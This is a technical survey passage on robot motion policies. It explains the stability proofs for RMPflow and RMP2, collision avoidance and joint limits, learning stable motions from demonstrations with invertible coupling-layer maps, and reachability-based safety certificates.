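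Suppose the stiff spring gets all the weight while the cart moves toward the target, and the soft spring gets all the weight while the cart moves away. A cart released 1 metre from the target passes it at 2 metres per second and travels 2 metres beyond it before the soft spring turns it back. The next swing reaches 4 metres and the one after that 8, because switching from the soft spring to the stiff one at each turning point quadruples the stored energy. A light brake in each controller would slow this growth but not stop it.

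Teams of robots often use an avoidance controller that takes over whenever a collision threatens. Li, Mukadam and colleagues (2019) point out in *Multi-Objective Policy Generation for Multi-Robot Systems Using Riemannian Motion Policies* that unexpected interactions between controllers can destabilise such a system. A sum of potential-based controllers stays stable if the weights are constant, but the weights need careful tuning. Strict priorities stop a less important controller from disturbing a more important one, but they can leave too few degrees of freedom when there are many objectives.

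Errors in the geometry can also cause instability. Cheng and colleagues simulated a single coordinate $q$ with the task map $x = 1/q$, which stretches the space near $q = 0$ as a barrier would. The system moved as designed when the calculation included the curvature term $c_k$, but became unstable when the term was left out. Extra damping that grew with speed restored stability, but the motion still differed from the design.

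### Two conditions for a stable combination

Li's theorem places two conditions on each RMP. The first is that its weight matrix must come from a Riemannian metric, a rule for measuring the size of a velocity that can vary from place to place. Here the metric $G_k$ may also vary with the velocity itself. The weight matrix has to be

$$
M_k = G_k + \tfrac12 \sum_i \dot x_{k,i}\, \frac{\partial g_{k,i}}{\partial \dot x_k},
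$$

where $g_{k,i}$ is the $i$-th column of $G_k$ and $\dot x_{k,i}$ the $i$-th component of the velocity. If the metric depends only on position, the sum vanishes and $M_k = G_k$.

The second condition concerns energy. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi_k$, such as the energy of a spring attached to the target, and defines the subtask's energy as

$$
V_k = \tfrac12\,\dot x_k^\top G_k\,\dot x_k + \Phi_k(x_k) .
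$$

If the subtask received exactly its desired acceleration $a_k$, this energy would have to obey

$$
\dot V_k \le -\alpha_k\big(\lVert \dot x_k\rVert\big),
$$

where $\alpha_k$ is a function that is zero at zero speed and increases with speed. So the energy must fall whenever the subtask's coordinates are moving.

The stiff spring in the cart example cannot meet this condition. Its potential would have to rise with distance from the target to account for the energy the cart gains on the way in. But it would also have to fall with distance, because the spring has no weight on the way out and takes no energy from the cart.

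The proof adds up the subtask energies, $V = \sum_k V_k$, and shows that $V$ is a Lyapunov function for the combined policy. Differentiating one subtask's energy gives

$$
\dot V_k = \dot x_k^\top M_k\,\ddot x_k + \dot x_k^\top\left(\xi_k + \nabla\Phi_k\right),
$$

where $\xi_k$ collects the effects of a metric that changes with position. For a single coordinate with metric $g$, it is $\tfrac12\dot x^2\,\partial g/\partial x$. This formula explains the first condition, since $M_k$ is exactly the matrix that multiplies the acceleration when one differentiates the energy.

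The difficulty is that the actual acceleration $\ddot x_k$ generally differs from the desired one, because the subtasks compete for the same joints. Since $\dot x_k = J_k\dot q$ and $\ddot x_k = J_k\ddot q + c_k$, these differences contribute

$$
\sum_k \dot x_k^\top M_k\left(\ddot x_k - a_k\right) = \dot q^\top \sum_k J_k^\top M_k\left(J_k\ddot q + c_k - a_k\right) = 0
$$

to the total. The last sum is zero because $\ddot q$ solves the least-squares problem, and at the minimum of a least-squares problem the weighted errors balance. One subtask may gain energy because it does not get its way, but the others lose at least as much. The total energy therefore changes at the same rate as if every subtask had received its desired acceleration:

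$$
\dot V \le -\sum_k \alpha_k\big(\lVert \dot x_k\rVert\big) \le 0 .
$$

LaSalle's invariance principle implies that the robot comes to rest, just as it implied that the cart with a spring and a brake comes to rest at its target. The argument assumes that $M$ is invertible and that the subtask coordinates together determine the joint positions. Otherwise the arm could keep folding, as it can under Khatib's controller. Cheng and colleagues suggest adding the joint positions as another subtask, with a little damping.

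Li introduces the two conditions as necessary for stability, but the theorem uses them as sufficient. RMPs that meet them always combine stably, and RMPs that break them sometimes do. The earlier RMPflow proof covered only RMPs that behave like virtual mechanical systems, which Cheng and colleagues call geometric dynamical systems:

$$
M_k\,\ddot x_k + \xi_k = -\nabla\Phi_k - B_k\,\dot x_k .
$$

Here $B_k$ is a damping matrix, and the energy falls at the rate $\dot x_k^\top B_k\dot x_k$. Every such system with positive damping in all directions meets both of Li's conditions. In one dimension, Cheng and colleagues also require that the metric never shrink as speed increases in either direction, which keeps the weight from becoming negative.

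Mukadam, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Riemannian Motion Policy Fusion through Learnable Lyapunov Function Reshaping*, warn that a stable policy can still perform poorly if its weight matrices are badly chosen. Their method, RMPfusion, multiplies the subtasks' contributions by additional weight functions, which a neural network can learn. They prove that the combined policy is stable whenever these functions are non-negative and never all zero at once, so even a badly trained network gives a stable policy.

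### From stability to collision avoidance

Li writes that stability can help show that a robot never hits an obstacle, but the theorem itself is not about obstacles. Collision avoidance follows if the energy grows without bound as the robot approaches the obstacle's surface, because a robot that starts with finite energy and never gains any cannot reach that surface.

An experiment by Cheng and colleagues with a particle in the plane supplies a suitable potential. Let $x$ be the distance to the obstacle, and let

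$$
w(x) = \frac{1}{x^4}, \qquad \Phi(x) = \tfrac12\,\beta\,w(x)^2 = \frac{\beta}{2x^8},
$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the repulsion. Suppose that none of the other potentials is ever negative. Then $\Phi(x)$ can never exceed the total energy at the start, $V(0)$, and rearranging gives

$$
x(t) \ge \left(\frac{\beta}{2V(0)}\right)^{1/8} .
$$

Cheng and colleagues set $\beta = 0.001$ when they combined avoidance with goal reaching. With a starting energy of $V(0) = 1$, the distance would never fall below 0.39 simulation units. A starting energy 100 times as large would lower this minimum only to 0.22.

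The weight can prevent contact even without a repulsive potential. In the same experiment the metric was $w(x)$ multiplied by a factor that, for a particle approaching the obstacle, is at least $\dot x^2$. The kinetic energy is therefore at least $\tfrac12\,\dot x^4/x^4$, and since it cannot exceed $V(0)$, the approach speed obeys

$$
|\dot x| \le \big(2V(0)\big)^{1/4}\,x .
$$

This is again the barrier condition $\dot h \ge -\gamma h$, where $h$ is the distance and $\gamma = (2V(0))^{1/4}$, so the particle never reaches the obstacle. In the simulation without a potential, particles curved around the obstacle. When Cheng and colleagues left out the curvature terms, the particles travelled in straight lines at constant speed.

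The same argument works for joint limits. RMPflow describes each joint by a coordinate $u$ that can take any real value, and an S-shaped function such as $\tanh$ maps $u$ to an angle between the joint's limits. The energy of a spring in $u$ grows without bound as the joint approaches a limit, so finite energy keeps the actual joint angle, not just the commanded one, strictly within the limits.

These arguments assume that the robot delivers the accelerations exactly and continuously, that the obstacle stands still, and that the control points cover the arm closely enough. If somebody pushes a pillar towards the arm, the energy can rise and the bound no longer holds. The speed bound also fails if the weight is finite at the surface. In the YuMi simulations, Cheng and colleagues capped the avoidance weight at a large but finite value on contact, so the weight alone could not rule out collisions.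 They observed no collisions in 120 runs, but if the runs are treated as independent trials, the true collision rate could still be as high as 2.5% at 95% confidence.

On the physical YuMi and Baxter robots, Cheng and colleagues left out the curvature terms and relied on stronger damping and slower motion. The robots picked and placed objects in clutter and opened drawers while people interfered. However, these demonstrations used a modified controller, and Cheng and colleagues reported no collision rate.

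### Correcting a controller that breaks the energy condition

Designing a metric and a potential that produce a particular motion can be difficult. An engineer may already have a controller from a motion planner, a human demonstration or a rule of thumb, but it may not satisfy the energy condition. Li's method RMP2-CLF makes the smallest correction needed to satisfy that condition. CLF stands for control Lyapunov function, an energy-like function that the controller can always decrease by choosing a suitable action.

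Let $\pi_k$ be the acceleration from the engineer's controller and $M_k\pi_k$ the corresponding force. At each instant the method finds the closest force $f_k$ that satisfies

$$
\dot x_k^\top f_k \le -\dot x_k^\top\left(\nabla\Phi_k + \xi_k\right) - \alpha_k\big(\lVert\dot x_k\rVert\big) .
$$

This is the energy condition with $f_k$ in place of $M_k a_k$. In the space of possible forces it permits everything on one side of a flat boundary. If $M_k\pi_k$ is already on that side, the method leaves it alone. Otherwise it moves the force straight to the boundary, which needs only a short formula. With distance measured in the ordinary way, the correction is

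$$
f_k = M_k\pi_k - \frac{e_k}{\lVert\dot x_k\rVert^2}\,\dot x_k ,
$$

where $e_k$ is the amount by which the original force breaks the inequality. The correction acts along the direction of motion, as a brake does. A force at right angles to the motion changes the path without changing the energy, so it passes through untouched.

Suppose a cart with metric 1, potential $\tfrac12x^2$ and $\alpha(s) = \tfrac12s^2$ is at $x = 1$, moving towards the target at speed 1, and the engineer's controller outputs an acceleration of $-3$. The inequality allows nothing below $-0.5$, so the method replaces $-3$ with $-0.5$. The cart can still speed up, but by less than it would under the potential's spring force alone. The choice of potential therefore limits how aggressive any controller can be.

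Li tested the method on a simulated robot moving in a plane, which had to reach a goal behind a round obstacle. Three controllers with the same metric and potential took different routes to the goal. One only followed the potential, one added a spiralling force, and one applied a sideways force that alternated over time. With RMPflow's original type of controller, the metric and potential determine the route, so changing it means redesigning them.

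In a second simulation, several robots had to cross an arena to the opposite side without colliding. With the original controllers, they met near the centre, where they oscillated and blocked one another. With spiral controllers, they all moved smoothly to their goals. Li also ran the method on five physical robots in the Robotarium, a laboratory that researchers can use remotely. The robots kept a pentagon formation while their leader spiralled towards a goal. These are single demonstrations, and Li gives no success rates.

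RMP2 does not apply this correction automatically. Li notes that RMP2 can represent any joint-space policy, since a neural network can serve as the only subtask, with the joint positions as its coordinates. But an unrestricted network may not satisfy the energy condition, and the stability theorem doesn't apply without it. To get the guarantee, an engineer has to correct the network's output as above or design the network so that it always meets the condition.

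### Coming to rest in the wrong place

The stability theorem guarantees that the robot will come to rest where the subtask forces cancel. Each subtask's force at rest is usually the negative gradient of its potential, in which case these resting points are the stationary points of the total potential $\Phi = \sum_k\Phi_k$. The goal may be one of them, but there can be others.

Suppose a goal lies one metre behind a wide, thin wall, and a robot is at a distance $x$ in front of the wall. The goal pulls the robot with a force equal to the distance between them, $1 + x$, and the wall pushes it back with a force of $0.011/x^2$. Ten centimetres from the wall, both forces equal 1.1, so the robot stops. Moving sideways takes it further from the goal, which pulls it back, so it stays there indefinitely. Its energy has decreased throughout and it has hit nothing, so every condition of the theorem holds.

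A point like this is a local minimum of the potential. In front of a round pillar, the forces can also cancel on the line through the pillar and the goal, but that balance may be so unstable that a small sideways push frees the robot. The crossing robots had a similar problem because their symmetrical paths led them all to the centre. Engineers call such a standstill between competing objectives a deadlock.

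The spiral controllers broke this symmetry but did not remove the stationary points. Li multiplies the spiralling force by the robot's speed, so the force vanishes when the robot stops, leaving the same forces as before. The spiral makes the robots less likely to deadlock in that arena, but it does not strengthen the theorem's guarantee.

Because the arm could get stuck in a local minimum, Cheng and colleagues counted a run in their YuMi tests as finished when the arm reached either its target or the closest position it could settle in, and they measured the remaining distance separately. A robot that must reach its goal in any solvable scene also needs something like a planner that looks ahead and supplies intermediate targets. The RMP policy can then handle the motion between them.

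### Computing the policy fast enough

A controller has to solve the least-squares problem many times per second. RMPflow does this by passing information along a tree, with the joint positions at the root and the subtasks at the leaves. Positions and velocities pass from the root to the leaves, and forces and weights pass back. The engineer has to design this tree, and a poor design repeats computation. For instance, the positions of the control points on the third link depend on the position of the second link, which a poorly designed tree computes more than once.

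RMP2 handles this bookkeeping with automatic differentiation, the technique used to train neural networks. Automatic differentiation software records every step of a calculation and can then compute the derivative of the result. The engineer writes the task maps as an ordinary program, which can reuse any intermediate result. A subtask, such as the distance between two parts of the arm, can depend on several earlier ones.

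The algorithm first computes each $x_k$ from $q$, then obtains $\dot x_k$ and $c_k$ by differentiation. Next it evaluates every $M_k$ and $a_k$. To find the joint force $f$, it forms the single number

$$
s = \sum_k x_k^\top M_k\,(a_k - c_k)
$$

and differentiates it with respect to $q$, treating $M_k$, $a_k$ and $c_k$ as constants. The derivative of $x_k$ is $J_k$, so the result is exactly $f = \sum_k J_k^\top M_k(a_k - c_k)$. A similar calculation with two copies of $x_k$ gives $M$. The computer never has to write out the individual Jacobians, which saves a great deal of work when there are many subtasks.

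Li and colleagues compared how computing requirements grow in three versions of the calculation. In the table, $N$ is the number of steps in the graph of task maps, $L$ the number of subtasks, $d$ the largest number of coordinates at any step, and $b$ the largest number of earlier results that a step uses directly.

| Method | Computing time | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Writing out every Jacobian | $O(Nbd^3L)$ | $O(NLd^2)$ |
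| RMPflow | $O(Nbd^3)$ | $O(Nd^2 + Ld^2)$ |
| RMP2 | $O(Nbd^3)$ | $O(Nd + Ld^2)$ |

RMP2 and RMPflow compute the same policy in similar time, but RMP2 needs less memory. In a timing test, RMP2's computation time grew in proportion to the size of the graph, while the time for the version with explicit Jacobians grew faster.

Li reports that RMP2 runs at around 300 Hz for a Franka Emika Panda, a seven-joint arm. That passage of the thesis gives the load as about 150 control points, but another gives it as around 50 control points and 150 avoidance RMPs, which matches an environment with three obstacles. The proof assumes continuous control, which a fast update rate only approximates on a real robot.

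Automatic differentiation also computes how a small change in any learned part of the policy would alter the joint accelerations. A learning algorithm can therefore train the weights, desired accelerations or even task maps directly, much as it would train a neural network.

### Geometric fabrics

Geometric fabrics are a successor to RMPs. Li credits them to Ratliff and colleagues (2021) and Van Wyk and colleagues (2022), who extended the RMP framework to Finsler geometry. Finsler geometry generalises Riemannian geometry by letting the length of a small step depend on its direction in more complicated ways. For example, a step towards an obstacle can count as longer than the same step away from it.

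The geometric part of a fabric bends the robot's path around obstacles and away from joint limits without adding energy, and a separate potential draws the robot to its target. Engineers can therefore change the path without changing where the robot comes to rest. The robot can still get stuck in a local minimum of the potential.

Recent work has placed learned policies on top of hand-designed fabrics. *Geometric Fabrics* (Van Wyk, Handa and colleagues, 2024) used reinforcement learning to train a robot hand to turn a cube. The learned policy acts on the fabric, whose dynamics shape the motion of the fingers. *DextrAH-G* (Lum, Matak and colleagues, 2024) trained a grasping policy entirely in simulation for an arm and hand with 23 motors. The policy uses depth images to decide how to grasp an object, while the fabric handles collision avoidance and joint limits.

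## Learning from demonstrations inside a stable policy class

A straight line to the goal is often the wrong path. Li gives two examples for a Franka arm. If the gripper starts inside a cabinet and must reach the handle on the outside of the open door, the straight line passes through the door. To close a drawer, the gripper must first touch the front of the drawer and then push horizontally. Designing such motions by hand is tedious, but a person can take hold of the arm and guide it through them, a method called kinesthetic teaching.

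Imitation alone doesn't guarantee that a robot reaches its goal, because nothing constrains a behaviour-cloned network to steer the robot towards the goal once it has drifted off the demonstrated path. Researchers have therefore built policy classes in which every policy brings the robot to the goal from any starting point, and the demonstrations determine only the route.

Most of these policies output velocities, which a lower-level controller tracks. This is simpler than working with accelerations because the curvature terms disappear. Such a policy is the function $f$ in $\dot x = f(x)$, where $x$ is, for example, the gripper's position.

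### Motions that always get closer to the goal

An early method of this kind is SEDS, which Khansari-Zadeh and Billard published in 2011. It blends several linear controllers. With the goal at the origin, the policy is

$$
\dot x = \sum_k \gamma_k(x)\,A_k\,x, \qquad \gamma_k \ge 0, \qquad \sum_k \gamma_k = 1 .
$$

Each matrix $A_k$ describes one way of moving towards the goal, and the weights $\gamma_k$ change with position, so different controllers dominate in different places. The training algorithm may choose any matrices for which $x^\top A_k x < 0$ whenever $x \neq 0$. The squared distance to the goal then shrinks all the time:

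$$
\frac{d}{dt}\,\tfrac12\lVert x\rVert^2 = x^\top\dot x = \sum_k \gamma_k(x)\; x^\top A_k\, x < 0 .
$$

The squared distance is therefore a Lyapunov function for every policy in the class, and every policy converges to the goal.

The same inequality limits what SEDS can learn. Li points out that SEDS can represent only motions that get closer to the goal at every moment. A gripper that starts behind the cabinet door, five centimetres from the handle on the other side, has to move away from the handle to get around the edge of the door. No policy in the class can do this, however many demonstrations the robot receives.

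Later methods tried to relax the restriction. CLF-DM (Khansari-Zadeh and Billard, 2014) learns a more flexible Lyapunov function, built from asymmetric quadratic terms. It learns the motion separately, without a stability guarantee, and corrects it while the robot runs, much as RMP2-CLF does. Neumann and Steil objected that these corrections may interfere significantly with the learned motion. CDSP (Ravichandar and Dani, 2019) uses the displacement between motions instead of the distance to the goal. It learns a metric in which neighbouring motions converge, a property known as contraction, but the metric must consist of sums of squared polynomials, which may be too limiting. Work on contraction has continued, for instance in Beik-Mohammadi's 2025 thesis on safe motion learning, *Geometry and Contraction*.

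### Straight lines in hidden coordinates

Another approach keeps the simple motion and changes the coordinates. If straight lines drawn on a rubber sheet all end at one point, stretching the sheet without tearing or folding it turns them into curves that still end at the same point.

Rana, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Euclideanizing Flows*, turned this idea into a learning method. Their stretching is a diffeomorphism, a smooth and invertible change of coordinates whose inverse is also smooth. It assigns to each position $x$ a point $y = \psi(x)$ in hidden coordinates, where the robot always moves straight to the goal at unit speed:

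$$
\dot y = -\frac{y - y^*}{\lVert y - y^*\rVert}, \qquad y^* = \psi(x^*) .
$$

Here $x^*$ is the goal. The Jacobian $J_\psi$ of the map translates this velocity back into real coordinates, which gives the policy

$$
\dot x = J_\psi(x)^{-1}\,\dot y .
$$

The hidden motion never changes. Training adjusts only $\psi$, to minimise the squared difference between the policy's velocities and the demonstrated ones.

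To prove convergence, take the hidden distance to the goal as the Lyapunov function, $V(x) = \lVert \psi(x) - \psi(x^*)\rVert$. It is zero only at the goal, because an invertible map never sends two points to the same place. It grows without limit far from the goal, because the inverse map sends every bounded region to a bounded region. Along the motion,

$$
\dot V = \frac{(y-y^*)^\top \dot y}{\lVert y-y^*\rVert} = -1 ,
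$$

so a robot that starts at a hidden distance of 4 arrives after 4 seconds. The demonstrations do not appear anywhere in this argument. A badly trained map may produce a strange detour, but the detour still ends at the goal.

The hidden velocity jumps to zero on arrival. A quadratic potential avoids this by slowing the robot as it approaches. Rana and colleagues tried several such alternatives and saw no significant difference in performance.

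The proof fails without invertibility. Li gives the example of a network that sends every position to zero. In hidden coordinates the robot is then always at its goal, so it counts as having converged without moving. A less obvious failure is the map $\psi(x) = x(x-1)$ on a line, which sends both $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ to zero, so a robot one metre from its goal would have a hidden distance of zero. An ordinary neural network can represent both maps, and a low training error does not prove that the learned map is invertible.

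### Coupling layers

The remaining problem is to build a flexible network that is invertible for every setting of its weights. Two earlier methods partly solved this. Neumann and Steil's τ-SEDS (2015) learned a diffeomorphism from several demonstrations, but derived it from the same asymmetric quadratic functions as CLF-DM. Perrin and Schlehuber-Caissier (2016) chained together many local shifts, but applied the result only to a single demonstration or an average of several.

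Euclideanizing flows use coupling layers, which Dinh and colleagues had developed in 2016 for modelling probability distributions. A layer splits its input $z$ into two parts, $z^a$ and $z^b$. It passes the first part on unchanged and uses it to scale and shift the second:

$$
z^a_{k} = z^a_{k-1}, \qquad z^b_{k} = z^b_{k-1}\odot \exp\!\big(s_k(z^a_{k-1})\big) + t_k(z^a_{k-1}) .
$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry, and $s_k$ and $t_k$ are learned functions. Undoing the layer takes one subtraction and one multiplication:

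$$
z^b_{k-1} = \big(z^b_{k} - t_k(z^a_{k})\big)\odot \exp\!\big(-s_k(z^a_{k})\big) .
$$

This works for any $s_k$ and $t_k$, even ones that aren't invertible, because the inverse needs only their values at $z^a$, which the layer leaves unchanged. The exponential is never zero, so the scaling can always be undone. If $s_k$ and $t_k$ are smooth, the layer and its inverse are smooth too. Successive layers swap the roles of the two parts so that every coordinate can change, and the whole chain is invertible because each layer is.

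A single layer can already represent motions that SEDS cannot. In two dimensions, take $s = 0$ and $t(x_1) = -4x_1^2$, so that

$$
y_1 = x_1, \qquad y_2 = x_2 - 4x_1^2 .
$$

The goal is the origin, which is $(0, 0)$ in both coordinate systems. A robot that starts at $(1, 0)$ has hidden coordinates $(1, -4)$ and follows the straight line $y_2 = -4y_1$ to the goal. In real coordinates this line is the curve $x_2 = 4x_1^2 - 4x_1$, which passes through $(0.5, -1)$. At that point the robot is about 1.12 from the goal, further than its starting distance of 1.

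Rana and colleagues used ten layers. Each $s_k$ and $t_k$ is a weighted sum of 200 cosine waves with randomly chosen frequencies, and training adjusts only the weights. A motion in the plane requires learning 4,000 weights. The cosines keep the map smooth, which suits human movement, and limiting how quickly they vary helps with small datasets. Training starts from the identity map, so the untrained policy moves straight to the goal.

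The proof does not limit the robot's speed. Where the map strongly compresses space, a speed of one in the hidden space can correspond to a very high real speed. If the commanded speed exceeds what the motors can deliver, the robot no longer follows the equations used in the proof.

### A learned metric that stays positive definite

A robot that combines several learned subtasks also needs a weight matrix for each one, and it can learn these matrices from demonstrations as well. For velocity policies, a subtask has a potential $\Phi$ and a metric $M$, and its desired velocity is

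$$
v = -M^{-1}\nabla\Phi .
$$

If the subtask gets this velocity, its potential changes at the rate $\dot\Phi = -\nabla\Phi^\top M^{-1}\nabla\Phi$. This rate is negative away from stationary points as long as $M$ is positive definite, meaning that $u^\top M u > 0$ for every nonzero vector $u$. A network that outputs the entries of $M$ without constraints could violate this condition. For example, in one dimension, a weight of $-1$ would drive the robot up the potential and away from its goal.

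Li describes a construction based on the Cholesky decomposition. The network outputs a lower-triangular matrix $L$, and the policy uses $M = LL^\top$. In two dimensions,

$$
L = \begin{pmatrix} a & 0\\ b & c\end{pmatrix}, \qquad u^\top LL^\top u = (a u_1 + b u_2)^2 + (c u_2)^2 .
$$

A sum of squares is never negative, and this one is zero only if both brackets are zero. If $a$ and $c$ are positive, that happens only when $u_1 = u_2 = 0$. The last layer of the network therefore takes the absolute values of $a$ and $c$ and adds a small positive constant, while $b$ can be anything. As with the coupling layers, the property holds for every weight setting.

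A positive definite metric can turn the robot's motion away from the negative gradient of a potential, but always by less than 90 degrees. If the potential were the squared distance to the goal, the robot would again have to get closer at every moment, as under SEDS. A policy for going around a cabinet door therefore needs a curved potential as well as a metric. A diffeomorphism $\psi$ can supply one by turning a simple potential $\Phi$ into $\Phi(\psi(x))$. By the chain rule, the gradient of the curved potential is $J_\psi^\top\nabla\Phi$, and because $J_\psi$ is invertible, the diffeomorphism introduces no new stationary points.

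### Handwriting

Rana and colleagues tested Euclideanizing flows on the LASA dataset, a standard set of 30 handwritten shapes with seven demonstrations of each. They trained a separate map for each shape and compared the 210 reproduced strokes with the originals. The mean and median errors were small relative to the 100 mm by 100 mm drawing area.

A few strokes came out much worse, mostly because the demonstrations crossed. The policy assigns one velocity to each position, so it cannot pass through the same point in two different directions. More data or training would not fix this, since no policy in the class can represent such a motion.

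The errors measure how well the policy copies the strokes it was trained on. The proof guarantees that the policy also reaches the goal from other starting points, but the only evidence that it takes a sensible route is visual, from plots of the velocity field. Rana and colleagues did not report a comparison with SEDS on the same shapes.

Training is slow because it requires computing and inverting the map's Jacobian. *Linearization and Identification of Multiple-Attractor Dynamical Systems through Laplacian Eigenmaps* (2022) avoids this step with a different learned diffeomorphism, and reports faster convergence and shorter training than Euclideanizing flows. Other researchers have extended the approach to new kinds of policy. Urain and colleagues used learned diffeomorphisms for policies that choose their actions at random, and *Let the Dynamics Flow* (2026) seeks stability for generative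 policies trained with flow matching, which turn random noise into actions through learned steps.

### Drawers and cabinet doors

Handwriting requires controlling only one point, but a gripper pushing a drawer must also face it correctly. In *Learning Reactive Motion Policies in Multiple Task Spaces from Human Demonstrations*, Rana, Li and colleagues (2019) therefore controlled three points on the hand of a seven-joint Franka arm: the centre of the gripper and the two fingertips. Each point was a separate subtask with its own learned potential and metric.

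This study preceded Euclideanizing flows and built its potentials differently. For each point, the algorithm picked the demonstration most similar to the others and built a valley-shaped potential around it, sloping down to the goal. It then trained a metric network on all the demonstrations, which took about 16 seconds per subtask on an ordinary processor. Where the demonstrations lie close together, the metric can make the robot follow them more tightly. The fitting procedure makes the goal a stationary point of the potential but does not rule out others, so its guarantee that the robot reaches the goal is weaker than the diffeomorphism's.

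A person gave six demonstrations of each task. The robot closed the drawer in all six trials and reached the cabinet handle from every demonstrated starting position. When someone moved the door during the motion, the robot adjusted and still reached the handle, because the policy measures positions relative to the target.

In another six trials, a cylinder stood between the robot and the drawer, and the robot went around it every time. The cylinder existed only in the control software, so the trials tested the avoidance policy but not the robot's ability to perceive a real object. Even with six successes in six independent trials, the failure rate could be as high as 39% (at 95% confidence). The drawer was in the same place during teaching and testing.

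None of the six drawer demonstrations included the cylinder. The robot avoided it because of a hand-written subtask, and another kept the joints within their limits. In general, Li recommends learning how to reach the target and specifying collision avoidance, joint limits and speed limits by hand. A designer can rule out collisions by giving the avoidance subtask unbounded energy near the obstacle, but a learned avoidance policy may lack this property. Successful demonstrations also contain no collisions, so a robot can learn little from them about how close is too close. Engineers already know the joint limits, so learning them would waste data. Li notes that a policy in which every task map and subtask is learned would lose all its advantages over an ordinary network.

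Combining subtasks weakens the guarantee that the arm will reach its goal. With a single subtask that has an invertible map, the arm can come to rest only at the goal, but adding an avoidance subtask can leave it stuck in a local minimum.

### Learning subtasks together or separately

In the Franka study, the robot learned each subtask separately and combined them only at run time, so the weight each subtask gets is poorly determined by training. A subtask's velocity is $-M^{-1}\nabla\Phi$, so multiplying both $M$ and $\Phi$ by 100 changes neither that velocity nor the training error, but it gives the subtask 100 times as much weight in the arm's combined motion.

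Suppose a hand-written subtask pulls the gripper forward at speed 1 with weight 10, while the demonstrations show it moving back at speed 1. If the learned subtask reproduces the demonstrated velocity with weight 1, the combined speed is $(10 - 1)/11$, or about 0.82 forward. With weight 100, it is about 0.82 backward. Training the subtask separately does not distinguish between these two cases, so an engineer has to rescale the weights by hand.

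Rana, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Coordinated Robot Motions*, instead trained all the subtasks together, with the hand-written ones included. Their training error compares the combined policy $\pi_\theta$ with the demonstrated joint velocity $\dot q^d$:

$$
\sum_{\text{data}}\ \sum_{k} \lambda_k \left\lVert J_k\,\dot q^d - J_k\,\pi_\theta(q^d)\right\rVert^2 .
$$

The constants $\lambda_k$ set the relative importance of the subtasks. Automatic differentiation propagates the error back through the least-squares step that combines the subtasks, so training balances the weights against one another.

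Because of the Jacobians $J_k$, the error includes only motion that affects at least one subtask. A person who guides a seven-joint arm usually watches the hand and lets the elbow move freely. Two demonstrations may therefore move the hand in the same way but have very different joint velocities at similar joint positions. A policy that imitates the joint velocities directly has to average these conflicting examples, so it cannot reproduce either the joint motion or the hand motion well.

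Rana and colleagues compared the methods on a seven-joint Sawyer robot with three tasks:

| Task | What the robot had to do | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Carry an object through a narrow passage and put it in a bowl | 14 |
| Placing 1 | Move an object from a low shelf to the top shelf at a set angle | 9 |
| Placing 2 | Pick an object up from a table, rotate the gripper a long way and put the object on a shelf | 12 |

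As in the Franka study, the learned subtasks controlled three points on the hand. A hand-written subtask with a fixed weight pulled the hand straight towards the goal. The first alternative to joint training learned the three subtasks separately, and the second learned a single subtask for the end of the arm.

On both placing tasks, joint training reproduced the demonstrated positions and orientations much more accurately than separate training. Rana and colleagues attribute this largely to the hand-written pull, which the separately trained subtasks had not learned to overcome. Learning three subtasks separately was sometimes worse than learning only one, perhaps because the three conflicted.

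They then ran each policy from ten new starting configurations and counted a run as a success if the robot completed the task without a collision. Joint training had higher success rates, which the paper shows in a bar chart without giving the numbers. On the inspection task, the methods copied the demonstrations about equally well, but their success rates differed greatly because even a small error can cause a collision in a narrow passage. Ten runs per policy allow only a coarse comparison, and even a policy that succeeded in all ten could have a failure rate of up to 26%.

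### Certifying the path as well as the arrival

A robot that is guaranteed to reach its goal can still collide with something on the way. In the coupling-layer example, the robot that starts at $(1, 0)$ would hit a small pillar at $(0.5, -1)$.

Vats, Xia and Figueroa (2026), in *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies*, close this gap by checking the robot's whole future path. Let $h(x)$ be the distance to the obstacle, negative inside it, and let $\phi_\tau(x)$ be the position that the policy reaches $\tau$ seconds after starting from $x$. The certificate is the smallest clearance along the way:

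$$
V(x) = \min_{0 \le \tau \le T} h\big(\phi_\tau(x)\big) .
$$

For a pillar of radius 0.1 centred at $(0.5, -1)$, a robot at $(1, 0)$ has a current clearance of $h \approx 1.02$ but a certificate of $V = -0.1$. (This $V$ is not a Lyapunov function.) Ames and colleagues built barrier functions similarly, from the smallest clearance during an evasive manoeuvre such as braking. Here the learned policy replaces the manoeuvre.

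For a robot with a free choice of actions, computing such a function means searching over all possible future actions, which quickly becomes intractable as the number of dimensions grows. A fixed policy leaves nothing to search over, so simulating it forward is enough. The proof makes three assumptions:

- The policy depends only on the current state and converges to a single goal.
- A known time $T$ exists after which the robot stays within some distance $\eta$ of the goal.
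- The obstacle does not reach into that neighbourhood of the goal.

Under these assumptions, $V(x) \ge 0$ exactly when the policy's path from $x$ avoids the obstacle forever. The first $T$ seconds are safe by the definition of $V$, and after that the robot is too close to the goal to hit the obstacle. The states with $V \ge 0$ form the largest forward invariant set outside the obstacle, because any larger set would include a state from which the unmodified policy leads to a collision.

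Convergence makes the calculation finite. If the distance to the goal shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-t}$, a robot that starts one metre away is within five centimetres after $\ln 20 \approx 3$ seconds. If a policy's hidden motion follows a straight line at unit speed, $T$ is exactly the initial hidden distance.

Such policies also simplify the geometry. Vats and colleagues sample points on the obstacle's boundary, map them into hidden coordinates and fit a circle around them. $V$ is then the clearance between a straight line and a circle, which has a short formula. The circle must enclose the whole mapped obstacle, including the parts between the samples. It usually also covers some free space, so the check may reject safe paths.

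If $V$ is negative, or a disturbance pushes it towards zero, a safety filter adds the smallest velocity correction that satisfies the barrier condition $\dot V \ge -\alpha V$, where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. When the planned path is already safe, the filter does nothing, even if the path passes close to the obstacle. In a simulated near miss, the filter never intervened, while a barrier based on current distance corrected the motion in 4% of time steps and a method that bends the velocity field around obstacles did so in 28%.

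If a robot starts on a collision course, the condition makes $V$ rise towards zero but does not ensure that $V$ reaches zero before the robot hits the obstacle. Vats and colleagues describe this as recovery behaviour. For head-on approaches, they add a second barrier condition on the current distance. In a simulation with a star-shaped obstacle, the robot reached the goal from every tested start when both conditions were used, but got trapped from some starts when only the distance condition was used.

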